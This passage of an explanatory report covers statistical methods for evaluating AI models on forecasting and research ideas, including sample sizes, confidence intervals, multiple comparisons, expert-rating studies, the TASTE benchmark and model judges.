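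Many published gaps are much smaller than 0.02. In Lu (2025), *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, the two best models scored 0.1352 and 0.1386, each with a standard error (the standard deviation an average would have across repeated studies) of about 0.01. Under the 0.15 assumption, confirming a gap that small would take about 15,000 questions. Comparing closely related models would probably take fewer, since their forecasts differ less. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions, which is one reason to generate questions automatically.

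All these figures assume independent questions, and questions about one research field rarely are. Lu describes tournaments that asked several questions about one economic figure, such as whether inflation would be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. The links between questions about a research field are less obvious. For example, a powerful new model may change the answers to questions about benchmark records, paper counts and funding all at once. A forecaster who expected fast progress would then do well or badly on all of them together, depending on the field's pace that year.

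When comparing two forecasters, the number of questions needed depends on how correlated the *differences* in their scores are across questions. Suppose, for illustration, that 440 questions fall into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between the differences within each group. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 440 questions give about as much information as 157 independent ones. If a single development affects every question, adding questions about the same field and period may help very little. Questions from other years or fields would help more.

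### Prompts, wording, samples and raters

A score can change for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source of variation | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Model A happens to know more about the chosen topics | More prompts |
| Wording | "Propose a bold study" brings out different ideas from "Propose a study" | Several wordings of the same request |
| Repeated samples | The same model gives a different reply to the same prompt | Several replies to each prompt |
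| Raters | One reader marks more harshly than another | More raters |

With one reply per prompt, the variance of the average score includes both the differences between prompts and the randomness of the replies. If the author collects K replies to each of n prompts and averages them, the variance becomes

(V_prompt + V_sample / K) / n

More replies shrink only the second term, but more prompts shrink both. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, which makes V_prompt 1/12 and V_sample 1/6. The standard errors for the author's possible designs would then be:

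| Design | Replies to read | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 1 reply each | 10 | 16 points |
| 10 prompts, 10 replies each | 100 | 10 points |
| 10 prompts, unlimited replies each | no limit | 9 points |
| 100 prompts, 1 reply each | 100 | 5 points |

For the same amount of reading, a hundred prompts give half the error of ten prompts answered ten times.

Repeated replies are still useful when new prompts are hard to produce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many tests and found that randomness in the replies usually mattered more than the choice of questions when the comparison was paired, meaning the two models' scores were compared question by question. On a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference was 11 percentage points without pairing or repeats. It fell to 8 with pairing, and to between 2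 and 4 when each model's score was also averaged over many replies. More repeats could not remove the remaining variation between questions.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found less benefit from repeats. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions first. In a safety test with three model judges, differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. More questions could not have removed the differences between judges, and a single reader, like the author, cannot measure them.

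Wording matters much more in some tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a request for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten wordings and 100 replies from each model to each wording. An automatic scorer rated the ideas for originality. Wording explained 36% of the variance in originality, the choice of model 41% and repeated sampling 11%. For the number of ideas per reply, wording explained only 4% and repeated sampling 34%. Some wordings included deliberate strategies, such as asking the model to act as a highly creative person, whereas Messing's wordings kept the task the same, which may explain much of the contrast. The study used only one object, so its percentages may not carry over to research proposals. It does show that when models are compared on one wording and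 one reply, a model can appear better because of a lucky wording or reply.

### Testing many models at once

At a significance threshold of 0.05, a test has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real difference. Comparing every pair of ten equally good models takes 45 tests, so on average about two pairs would look significantly different by chance. With 20 independent tests of models that don't differ, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

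The number of tests grows quickly when an evaluation has several settings. Arawjo gives the example of eight models, each tried with five prompts. That makes 40 combinations and 780 possible comparisons, of which about 39 would be significant by chance if all the combinations were equally good. Using more criteria also adds tests. If two equally good models are compared on twelve independent checks, the chance of a false difference on at least one is up to 46%.

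The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 45, or about 0.001. This is stricter than necessary when the tests are related, as they are when every model answers the same prompts, and Arawjo recommends methods that account for this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of many models. After correction, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

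Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't work if the author hides how many she made. If she tries six models and reports only the most striking pair, readers will think she made one comparison when she made 15. She can avoid this by naming the main comparison before she sees any outputs.

### The dispute over error bars

Miller's 2024 paper, written at the AI company Anthropic, argued that researchers should treat evaluations as experiments. Besides pairing and power calculations, it recommends reporting standard errors, adjusting them when questions come in groups, and reducing the randomness of replies. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the adjustment made the standard error three times as large. Miller's basic interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve approximately:

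p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that the interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) is usually too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For 7 good outputs out of 10, it runs from 42% to 98%. For 10 out of 10, it runs from 100% to 100%, which would rule out any failures on the evidence of ten outputs. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 72% to 100%.

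Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true rates. At 100 questions, the bell-curve formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which start from a stated assumption about the true rate and update it with the data. If we first assume that all rates are equally likely, a result of 7 out of 10 gives a Bayesian interval of 39% to 89%, almost the same as Wilson. Their main simulations drew the true rates from that same assumption, which favours the Bayesian method, but in tests with other assumptions it generally did no worse than the bell-curve formula. They deliberately gave no exact number of questions above which that formula is safe.

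Later work accepts much of this criticism but disagrees about the best replacement. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adopts Bayesian intervals and proves that, if all rates are assumed equally likely at the start, they rank models in the same order as plain averages, so the dispute is only about the error bars. Arawjo tested methods for 15 to 100 items on simulated data and samples from real benchmarks. The Wilson interval did well for a single yes-or-no score. For paired scores, an older method by Bonett and Price was more dependable in the worst cases than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. For fewer than 100 items, Arawjo also advises against the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

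*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on similar questions in general. If the author cares only about her ten prompts, she needs to allow for the randomness of replies but not for the choice of prompts. Most people who compare models also want to know about prompts they have not yet written, so they need to allow for both.

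For studies like hers, the choice of formula matters less than the dispute might suggest. With 70 good outputs out of 100, the bell-curve formula gives 61% to 79% and Wilson gives 60% to 78%. Ignoring groups of related questions mattered far more in Qiu's experiment. The Wilson interval is still a sensible default for independent outputs, because it is just as easy to calculate and behaves better near 0% and 100%.

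### What a small study can report

Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, partly because errors are hardest to control with so few, but Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals for as few as three. The author can report her counts and Wilson intervals, provided she states that her prompts cover three tasks and that the intervals treat them as a sample from one mixture. With three or four prompts per task, she should report each task's results as counts and not rank the models on that task.

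She can also report the probability that A is better than B, as Bowyer and colleagues suggest. If she assumes that all true rates are equally likely beforehand and that the two models' results are independent, scores of 7 and 5 give a probability of about 81%. That may be enough for choosing between two chatbots at the same price, but it is weak support for a published claim. The probability is also calculated from her marks, so it doesn't correct for any bias in her marking.

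A count of zero also needs a confidence interval. If none of ten outputs contains an invented reference, the 95% Wilson interval still includes true rates of up to 28%.

The evaluation can also serve as a pilot. If she collects several replies to each prompt and has a second person rate them, she can estimate how much the scores vary between prompts, replies and raters, and use those estimates in the formulas for a larger study. Such estimates are rough. In one of Qiu's analyses, pilots of 15 questions produced correlations from 0.00 to 0.61, so a careful plan would use a value near the upper end.

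## Blind ratings by experts

The study of physics project plans relied on four specialists, while larger studies collect blind ratings from many experts. Later work builds mainly on one of these larger studies, a year-long comparison of human and model ideas by Si and colleagues that involved 104 researchers in language technology.

### Making the ideas comparable

Si and colleagues restricted the study to research on how to prompt language models, which needs little computing hardware, so other researchers could carry out the ideas later. They also set seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. If people and the model had chosen topics freely, the model's proposals might have covered safer topics, and reviewers might have scored them lower for the topic rather than the idea. Each of 49 researchers chose one of the seven topics and wrote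 a proposal, and the system then produced a proposal on the same topic. Both sets therefore had the same number of proposals on each topic, such as 11 on factuality and 4 on mathematics.

The writers, mostly doctoral students, had published an average of 12 papers each. They had ten days, spent about five and a half hours on the task, and received $300 each, with a further $1,000 for the five ideas that reviewers rated best. The writers and the model received the same instructions, example and template, which had sections for a title, the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan.

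Proposals written to the same template can still differ in tone, which can reveal whether a person or a model wrote them. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style, a step they call *style normalisation*. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human proposals from the model's were right half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Because the rewriting could also have changed an idea, the first author compared each human proposal with its original to check that no content was missing. The human proposals averaged 902 words and the model's 1,186, a difference that a rewrite cannot be expected to remove if it keeps all the content. Reviewers who take detail as a sign of careful thought could have favoured the longer proposals.

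The first author picked another set of 49 proposals from the model's output by hand instead of using the system's ranking. The system had also chosen 17 of them.

Then 79 researchers, 72 of whom had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals before, wrote 298 reviews. Each reviewed two to seven proposals on topics of their choice, including at least one by a human and one by the model, and nobody reviewed a proposal from their own institution. A review took 32 minutes on average. Reviewers scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for each score. The form used an *anchored* scale, which describes what the scores mean and is meant to make reviewers use the numbers in the same way.

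### Higher novelty scores and uncertain differences elsewhere

Most proposals had two or three reviews and most reviewers wrote several, so the unit of analysis could be the review, the idea or the reviewer. Si and colleagues calculated p-values all three ways. The table gives the average scores over all reviews for human ideas and for the system's own choices, followed by the p-value from each analysis.

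| Score | Human | Model | p, by review | p, by idea | p, by reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | below 0.01 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

These p-values include a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This has the same effect as dividing the significance threshold by that number. Results above 1 are reported as 1.00 because a probability cannot be higher. The per-reviewer analysis compares each reviewer's average score for the model's ideas with their average for human ideas, so it does not matter if some reviewers are harsher than others.

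The novelty result holds in all three calculations. When each idea is the unit of analysis, the model's ideas score 0.76 points higher, with a 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, of about 0.2 to 1.3. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen model idea would score higher on novelty than a randomly chosen human one about two times in three. The difference is real but moderate, and many human ideas scored higher than many of the model's.

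The result for excitement is less clear. The difference is statistically significant when each review or each reviewer is treated as one data point, but not when each idea is. The analysis by idea is the relevant one for predicting how the same system's next 49 ideas would be rated, so the question remains open.

The feasibility scores did not differ significantly, but the 95% interval, treating each idea as one data point, runs from a loss of 0.8 points for the model to a gain of 0.3. The data are therefore consistent with a loss in feasibility as large as the gain in novelty. Confirming the observed difference of 0.23 points would take about 570 ideas in each group. Si and colleagues say that their study was too small to settle the question.

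The hand-picked ideas scored a little higher than the system's own choices on every scale. Their average overall score was 5.34. Their advantage over human ideas was statistically significant when each review or each reviewer was treated as one data point, but narrowly missed significance when each idea was (p = 0.06).

### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores separated those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same calculation gives 66.0% for papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for language-model papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in 2024.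 Reviewers of papers can also look at results, which ideas don't yet have.

Low agreement among reviewers weakens conclusions about single ideas more than conclusions about groups of ideas. If reviewers err at random, their errors largely cancel over 49 ideas, so a higher average novelty score for the model's ideas can be meaningful even though one reviewer's score reveals little about any one of them. A research group could not reliably pick the best five proposals from two or three reviews of each.

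Averaging ratings does not remove errors that reviewers share, and unfamiliar vocabulary can mislead most specialists in the same way. In 80 of the 298 reviews, reviewers linked to an existing paper to argue that a method was not new, but they still missed the source of the "resonance graph" proposal.

The overall score closely tracked excitement but barely reflected feasibility. Its correlation was 0.854 with excitement, 0.725 with novelty and 0.642 with expected effectiveness, but only 0.097 with feasibility. It would therefore have been a poor guide for a small team that needed a project it could finish. The reviewers may have had good reason to give feasibility little weight, since every proposal was a prompting project that needed little equipment, and feasibility had the highest average of all the scores. But the scores given to the written proposals did not predict success well. When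 researchers later carried out ideas from the study, the advantage of the model's ideas disappeared, as Kanke (2026) notes in *RTASTE*.

The human baseline was not especially demanding. In a later survey, 37 of the 49 writers said they had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, close to the middle. The system's entries, by contrast, were selected from about 200 distinct candidates on each topic. Researchers also have reasons to keep their best ideas to themselves, since a good paper is worth more to a doctoral student than a chance of $1,000. The study shows that reviewers found a model's selected ideas more novel than researchers' ordinary ones. It is unknown how the model's ideas would compare with those that researchers choose to spend a year on.

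### Paired discussion in TASTE

Expert scores are a weak standard for judging anything else if specialists who read the same proposal barely agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to obtain expert preferences reliable enough to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to understand and prevent harm from AI systems.

All the proposals in the benchmark came from a model. The researchers began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated those proposals, added some questions of their own, and kept 45 as prompts. One prompt is about what research would help when defences score well on a benchmark but fail against new attacks once in use. The system wrote 80 proposals for each prompt, and several rounds of selection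 reduced these to three per prompt, or 135 in all. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, which the researchers thought raised quality but made the proposals somewhat less novel. The benchmark tests only the ability to judge ideas, and can't show whether people or models have better ones because it contains no human proposals.

Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals, with four raters for each prompt. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. The rubric defined 1 as a typical idea from a language model, 3 as one from a research fellow, and 5 as one from an experienced full-time researcher. Raters also recorded their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five prompts, or six minutes for each proposal of 200 to 250 words. The four raters then split into two pairs,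 and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements over those five prompts. Afterwards each rater revised their own scores.

This procedure comes from *structured elicitation*, the practice of fixing in advance how experts give and revise their judgements. In the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer applied in an experiment published in 1963, experts answer separately, receive a summary of the group's answers, and answer again over several rounds. They do not meet, so nobody has to give way to a senior or forceful colleague. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), for which Hemming and colleagues wrote a practical guide in 2018, experts make private estimates, discuss their differences as a group, and then make second private estimates, which the organiser combines into one.

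Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to IDEA, but they did not combine the revised scores into a single group average. This let them compare each person's preferences with those of the two *held-out* researchers in the other pair, who had rated the same proposals but had taken no part in the conversation. They compared preferences only across pairs because two people who have just talked tend to agree whether or not they are right.

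Structured elicitation usually asks experts for quantities or probabilities, such as the size of an animal population, that someone may eventually be able to check. A preference between two proposals can't be checked this way, so evaluators have to rely more on agreement among the experts.

### Where the gain in agreement came from

Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of held-out researchers 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. For judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, the figure was 68%. The full results show that neither step achieved this alone:

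| Agreement with held-out researchers | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Over all judgements, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. Among confident judgements made without discussion, agreement was 59%. Perhaps talking to a colleague teaches people which opinions they can defend, so that a "strong" judgement is more informative afterwards. Chance could also explain much of the gap between 59% and 68%, because each figure is based on only 60 to 75 comparisons and the difference is about as large as its standard error.

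Other results in the paper favour discussion. Among confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the scores, agreement on proposals from different prompts was 59% before discussion and 79% after. To test whether a second opinion would have been enough, Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's first scores with those of the discussion partner. Agreement was then 57%, no better than with the first scores alone.

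The results for individual researchers are weaker evidence than they seem. All seven people who gave confident judgements after discussion agreed with held-out researchers more often on those judgements than on their first ones. But one of them accounted for 30 of the 58 comparisons and improved only from 59% to 62%, while the largest improvement, from 60% to 100%, came from someone with seven comparisons. An improvement is plausible, but its size could easily differ with ten other researchers.

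A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A short conversation can clear these up. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which only an experiment could settle. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, where there may be no correct answer.

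In one case, a pair of researchers ranked proposals about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. One preferred a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave traces inside the model, because it was a simple first step. The other thought this plan merely did what the task prompt asked and preferred a more original one. Although they understood each other, neither changed their ranking.

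### Two estimates of human agreement

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if the same researcher had scored them at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both judgements after discussion. That researcher's preference became the label that a model has to match. The two proposals could come from different prompts because every proposal had an overall score. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

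They then estimated how often other researchers would agree with the labels. For each proposal in a pair, they drew a score from one of the held-out researchers and checked whether the higher score went to the preferred proposal. It did 77% of the time, over the 85 pairs without a tie. This figure depends somewhat on which pairs the limit removed, and random removals gave figures from 70% to 82%.

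When the two proposals come from different prompts, this method often compares scores from two different people. A harsh researcher might give the better proposal a 2 while a lenient one gives the worse proposal a 3. The method counts this as a disagreement with the label, although either person might have preferred the better proposal after reading both. Baig and colleagues therefore think 77% is slightly too low.

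The more usual way to measure agreement uses only researchers who scored both proposals, and gives 83%. This removes the noise from harsh and lenient scoring. But only four people rated each prompt, so for many pairs no suitable researcher had seen both proposals. The 83% therefore covers only 50 of the 92 pairs, a different set from the one behind the 77%. With 50 pairs the standard error is about five points, so the 77% and 83% are compatible. The 77% is better to compare with a model's score because it covers nearly all the pairs the models were given.

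### What the filtering gains and loses

A simple calculation shows why Baig and colleagues needed the filter. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability

A = a² + (1 − a)²

which gives

a = [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2

If experts agree on 53% of the unfiltered pairs and 77% of the filtered ones, even a perfect judge would match only 62% of the unfiltered labels and 87% of the filtered ones. Distinguishing a perfect judge from someone who guesses, with 80% power, would take about 130 unfiltered pairs but only about a dozen filtered ones. More pairs can make up for noisy labels in principle, but distinguishing two models of middling ability would take far more than 130.

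The filter used only one researcher's confidence and scores, not whether anyone else agreed, so the 77% is not circular. It may be slightly too high, because the researchers checked their choice of filter on the same data that produced the estimate.

The main drawback of filtering by confidence and score gap is that it narrows the range of cases. Four researchers judging three pairs of proposals for each of 45 prompts could have given up to 540 preferences, and only 19 of these passed the filter. Someone choosing between three reasonable proposals for the same problem usually faces the kind of pair that the filter removes, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still be no help with that choice.

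The labels also come from few people. One researcher set 38 of the 92 labels, three researchers together set 79, and four of the ten set none. The held-out scores come from a wider group, which shows that the labels do not just reflect one person's taste. But all ten researchers came through two organisations in the same small field.

That matters because the calculation above assumes independent errors. If all ten share a mistaken belief about which techniques will work on future models, they will agree more often without being right more often. Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to check whether the researchers' choices were right. These researchers may also have put novelty ahead of practicality, as the reviewers in 2024 did. When Baig and colleagues used five models to rate which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was easier to complete, the researchers tended to prefer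 the proposal rated more novel and to reject the one rated easier.

Baig and colleagues accept these limits because they see no better standard. They argue that human judgement is the only thing to compare a model with on the tasks that are hardest to verify. Because they think the right answer is unclear where people disagree, they looked for cases where people agree. They add that a model that predicts experts' judgements well could stand in for a researcher's feedback in everyday work. These reasons justify using the benchmark to measure how well a model predicts experienced researchers' clear preferences, but not how often it would pick the project that turns out better.

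In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare proposals from their system with paraphrased human ones, without a discussion stage or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the comparisons, but the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, and raters choosing at random would produce the same even split. Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise and conclude that the reviewers would have needed more time and a discussion. An evaluator who finds no difference between two sources should therefore report how far the raters agreed, because a tie can mean either that the sources are equally good or that the ratings are mostly noise.

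Based on the published timetable, rating and discussion took about 90 researcher-hours, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark.

### How models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the answers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, Kimi K3 59%, Grok 4.5 58%, and the lowest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the benchmark can hardly rank the models.

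Even the top score could be due to chance, because if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning effort, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. This suggests some real ability, but it is also the most striking of many results, so it could be due to chance too.

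The comparison with people (60% against 77%) also needs qualifying. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models had not, and before discussion the researchers' agreement was close to chance. Four proposals also appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without them, human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. It is fair to conclude that models predicted the labels less well than researchers did after a discussion, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

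One cause of the models' errors is that they often ignored an instruction in the rubric. It told raters to disregard how well a proposal answered its prompt, because all of them answered it well enough. When both proposals came from the same prompt, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on how well each proposal fitted it, against 5% when the prompts differed. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on pairs from different prompts and only 31% on pairs from the same prompt when it could see the prompt. Hiding the prompt raised the average score of five models on same-prompt pairs by 17 points. There are only 18 such pairs, so the exact numbers mean little, but the scores and the justifications both suggest that models were judging fit to the prompt.

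The models released after Fable 5 did no better. Claude Opus 5, which came out about six weeks later, matched 51% of the labels and GPT-5.6-sol matched 48%, although Baig and colleagues note that both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, guessing could plausibly produce a score as low as about 40%, so a score slightly under 50% does not mean that a model's taste is opposite to the researchers'.

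### Experts as competitors

*Ideation Arena* raises the problem that fluent prose can pass for scientific value. One way to avoid this is to have experts do the task themselves and compare their results with the model's. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does this for experiment design, using eight open-ended problems from AI research. The model decides what experiment to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs it and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next, and this repeats until it has used up a fixed budget of computing or time. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems, at least two on each, and the best of their attempts on each problem became the baseline.

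Sherburn measures how much computing a model needs to match the best expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert, an advantage of 2.3 times (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average. On this measure, frontier models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final score, the same models double their advantage about every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. A forecast of AI progress therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure, even though no one had to rate the results.

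Models can do better than experts here and still score poorly on TASTE because the two benchmarks test different skills. Sherburn gives the model a problem and asks how to make progress on it, whereas the safety researchers had to decide which problem was worth four months of someone's time. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

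Kanke found something similar when models proposed small experiments based on recent papers and ranked their own proposals. Other models judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. However, Kanke found no evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was a better choice than the first one it wrote down. In all these studies, models seem better at designing or proposing research than at choosing what is worth doing. But the choice of question is also the hardest part to score, so some of the apparent weakness may come from the measurements.

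## Language models as judges

Each pair in TASTE took about an hour of expert time. A model judge can read two proposals in seconds, which is why many evaluations of research ideas now leave most or all of the scoring to models.

### Scores, comparisons and tournaments

The simplest method is to have a model score each item directly against a rubric. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, gave models an idea, the abstracts of about 25 related papers, and a scale from 1 (everything in the idea already exists) to 5 (highly innovative). Scoring 200 ideas this way takes 200 requests. But judges tend to give nearly everything a similar score. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had two judges score research questions from six models on whether they addressed a gap in the literature. Every model's best questions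 averaged between 2.72 and 2.98 out of 3.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two ideas and picks the better one. A *tournament* turns many such comparisons into a ranking. Suppose a judge sees each of the six pairs of four ideas, W, X, Y and Z, in both orders. W beats the other three both times, and X and Y both beat Z. The judge picks whichever of X and Y is shown first, so each gets half a win.

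| Idea | against W | against X | against Y | against Z | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 / 3 = 1 |
| X | 0 | – | ½ | 1 | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | ½ | – | 1 | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 / 3 = 0 |

If the judge had seen each pair only once, with X before Y, X would have come second for no good reason.

A full tournament of G ideas needs G(G − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four ideas but 19,900 for 200. Larger tournaments can compare only some of the pairs and fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each idea a strength a and assumes that

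P(i beats j) = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(aᵢ) + exp(aⱼ))

In the example, W's estimated strength would be infinite, because no finite value makes a win certain. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to interpret only the ranks in such cases.

Several judges can vote as a panel. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 70% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between judges' errors as part of their reliability.

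### Judges trained on past outcomes

An evaluator can also *fine-tune* a judge, which means training an existing model further on examples with known outcomes. Three projects did this, each with a different kind of outcome. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the prestige of the journal that published a paper. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used leaderboards, which are public tables of methods' scores on a test.

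| Project | What the label records | Trained judge | General models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Which of four tiers the journal belongs to | 59.2% | 31.1% (average of 11) |
| Tong and colleagues | Which of two papers has more citations | 82.7% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Mule and colleagues | Which of two methods scored higher on a benchmark | 77.1% | 61.1% (GPT-5) |

Guessing would score 25% in every row. In the last two rows, it would score that because the judge has to pick the right item in both orders.

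The first result comes from 120 short pitches based on management papers. Each pitch gave the research question and the theory but not the methods or results. The researchers also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to rate the pitches, and each pitch got about three ratings. Individual raters were right 36.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time on the 89 pitches without a tie. The general models were too generous, and six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, where a quarter of the pitches belonged.

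However, much of the trained judge's lead may come from having learned the boundaries between tiers. When models only had to pick which of two pitches came from the better journal, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, the same model before fine-tuning 76.0%, and three other general models between 74% and 79%. So general models can order pitches much better than you would expect from the 31.1%. Similarly, the editors' ratings showed almost no agreement on the exact tier but moderate agreement on the order.

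Tong and colleagues trained a judge to pick the more cited paper in each of about 720,000 pairs, matched by field and date. Training raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, but it beat GPT-5.4 by only 11 pairs in a test of 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, with 87.5% against the judge's 83.5%. The judge also chose the paper with the higher conference review scores in 88.5% of pairs, up from 76.8% before training, so the judge learned something broader than citation counts.

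The leaderboard judge has a clear lead on its main test, but that test compares different methods on the same leaderboards used in training. The judge may have learned which kinds of method tend to win there. On newer benchmarks outside language processing, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Another version, trained to explain its choices, scored 49.1%, but its explanations often became superficial. For instance, it would call one idea "more recent" although the descriptions contained no dates.

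None of these labels measures the quality of an idea directly. The tier of journal that publishes a paper also depends on the paper's results and writing, which the pitches left out, and on the journal's preferences. Citations reflect how many people work on a topic, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few at first. A leaderboard position is the most objective of the three, but it covers only methods that somebody tested and published, and a method can improve a benchmark score even if researchers learn little from it.

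The case for trained judges is still strong. Gong and colleagues trained judges for eight fields for about $80 in fees plus 72 hours on one high-end processor. Their stated confidence was also informative. The judges were right 94.6% of the time on average on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, so an editor could use them to sort the clear cases and read the rest. But a trained judge doesn't always beat a better general model. In *LigBench*, training raised a small model's accuracy at predicting which of two papers had the better overall review rating from 50.6% to 75.5%, while GPT-5 reached 82.0% without that training.

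### Failures on novelty and soundness

In the 2024 ideation study by Si and colleagues, the best model judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with each other (56.1%). Those models are long out of date, and no judge could have scored very well when the reviewers agreed so little. Later studies used more data and newer models.

Schopf and Färber built their benchmark, RINoBench, from 1,381 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed about novelty, and used a model to turn each paper into a short description of its idea. They then tested seven models on 277 of the ideas. Their main measure, macro F1, is high only if a model gives each of the five novelty scores to the right ideas and to few others. The best model, GPT-5, reached 17.2 out of 100, while picking scores at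 random would get about 18.5, given how the true scores are distributed. GPT-5 was off by 0.93 points on average, and giving every idea a 3 would have produced an average error of 0.86. No model gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas whose true score was 1.

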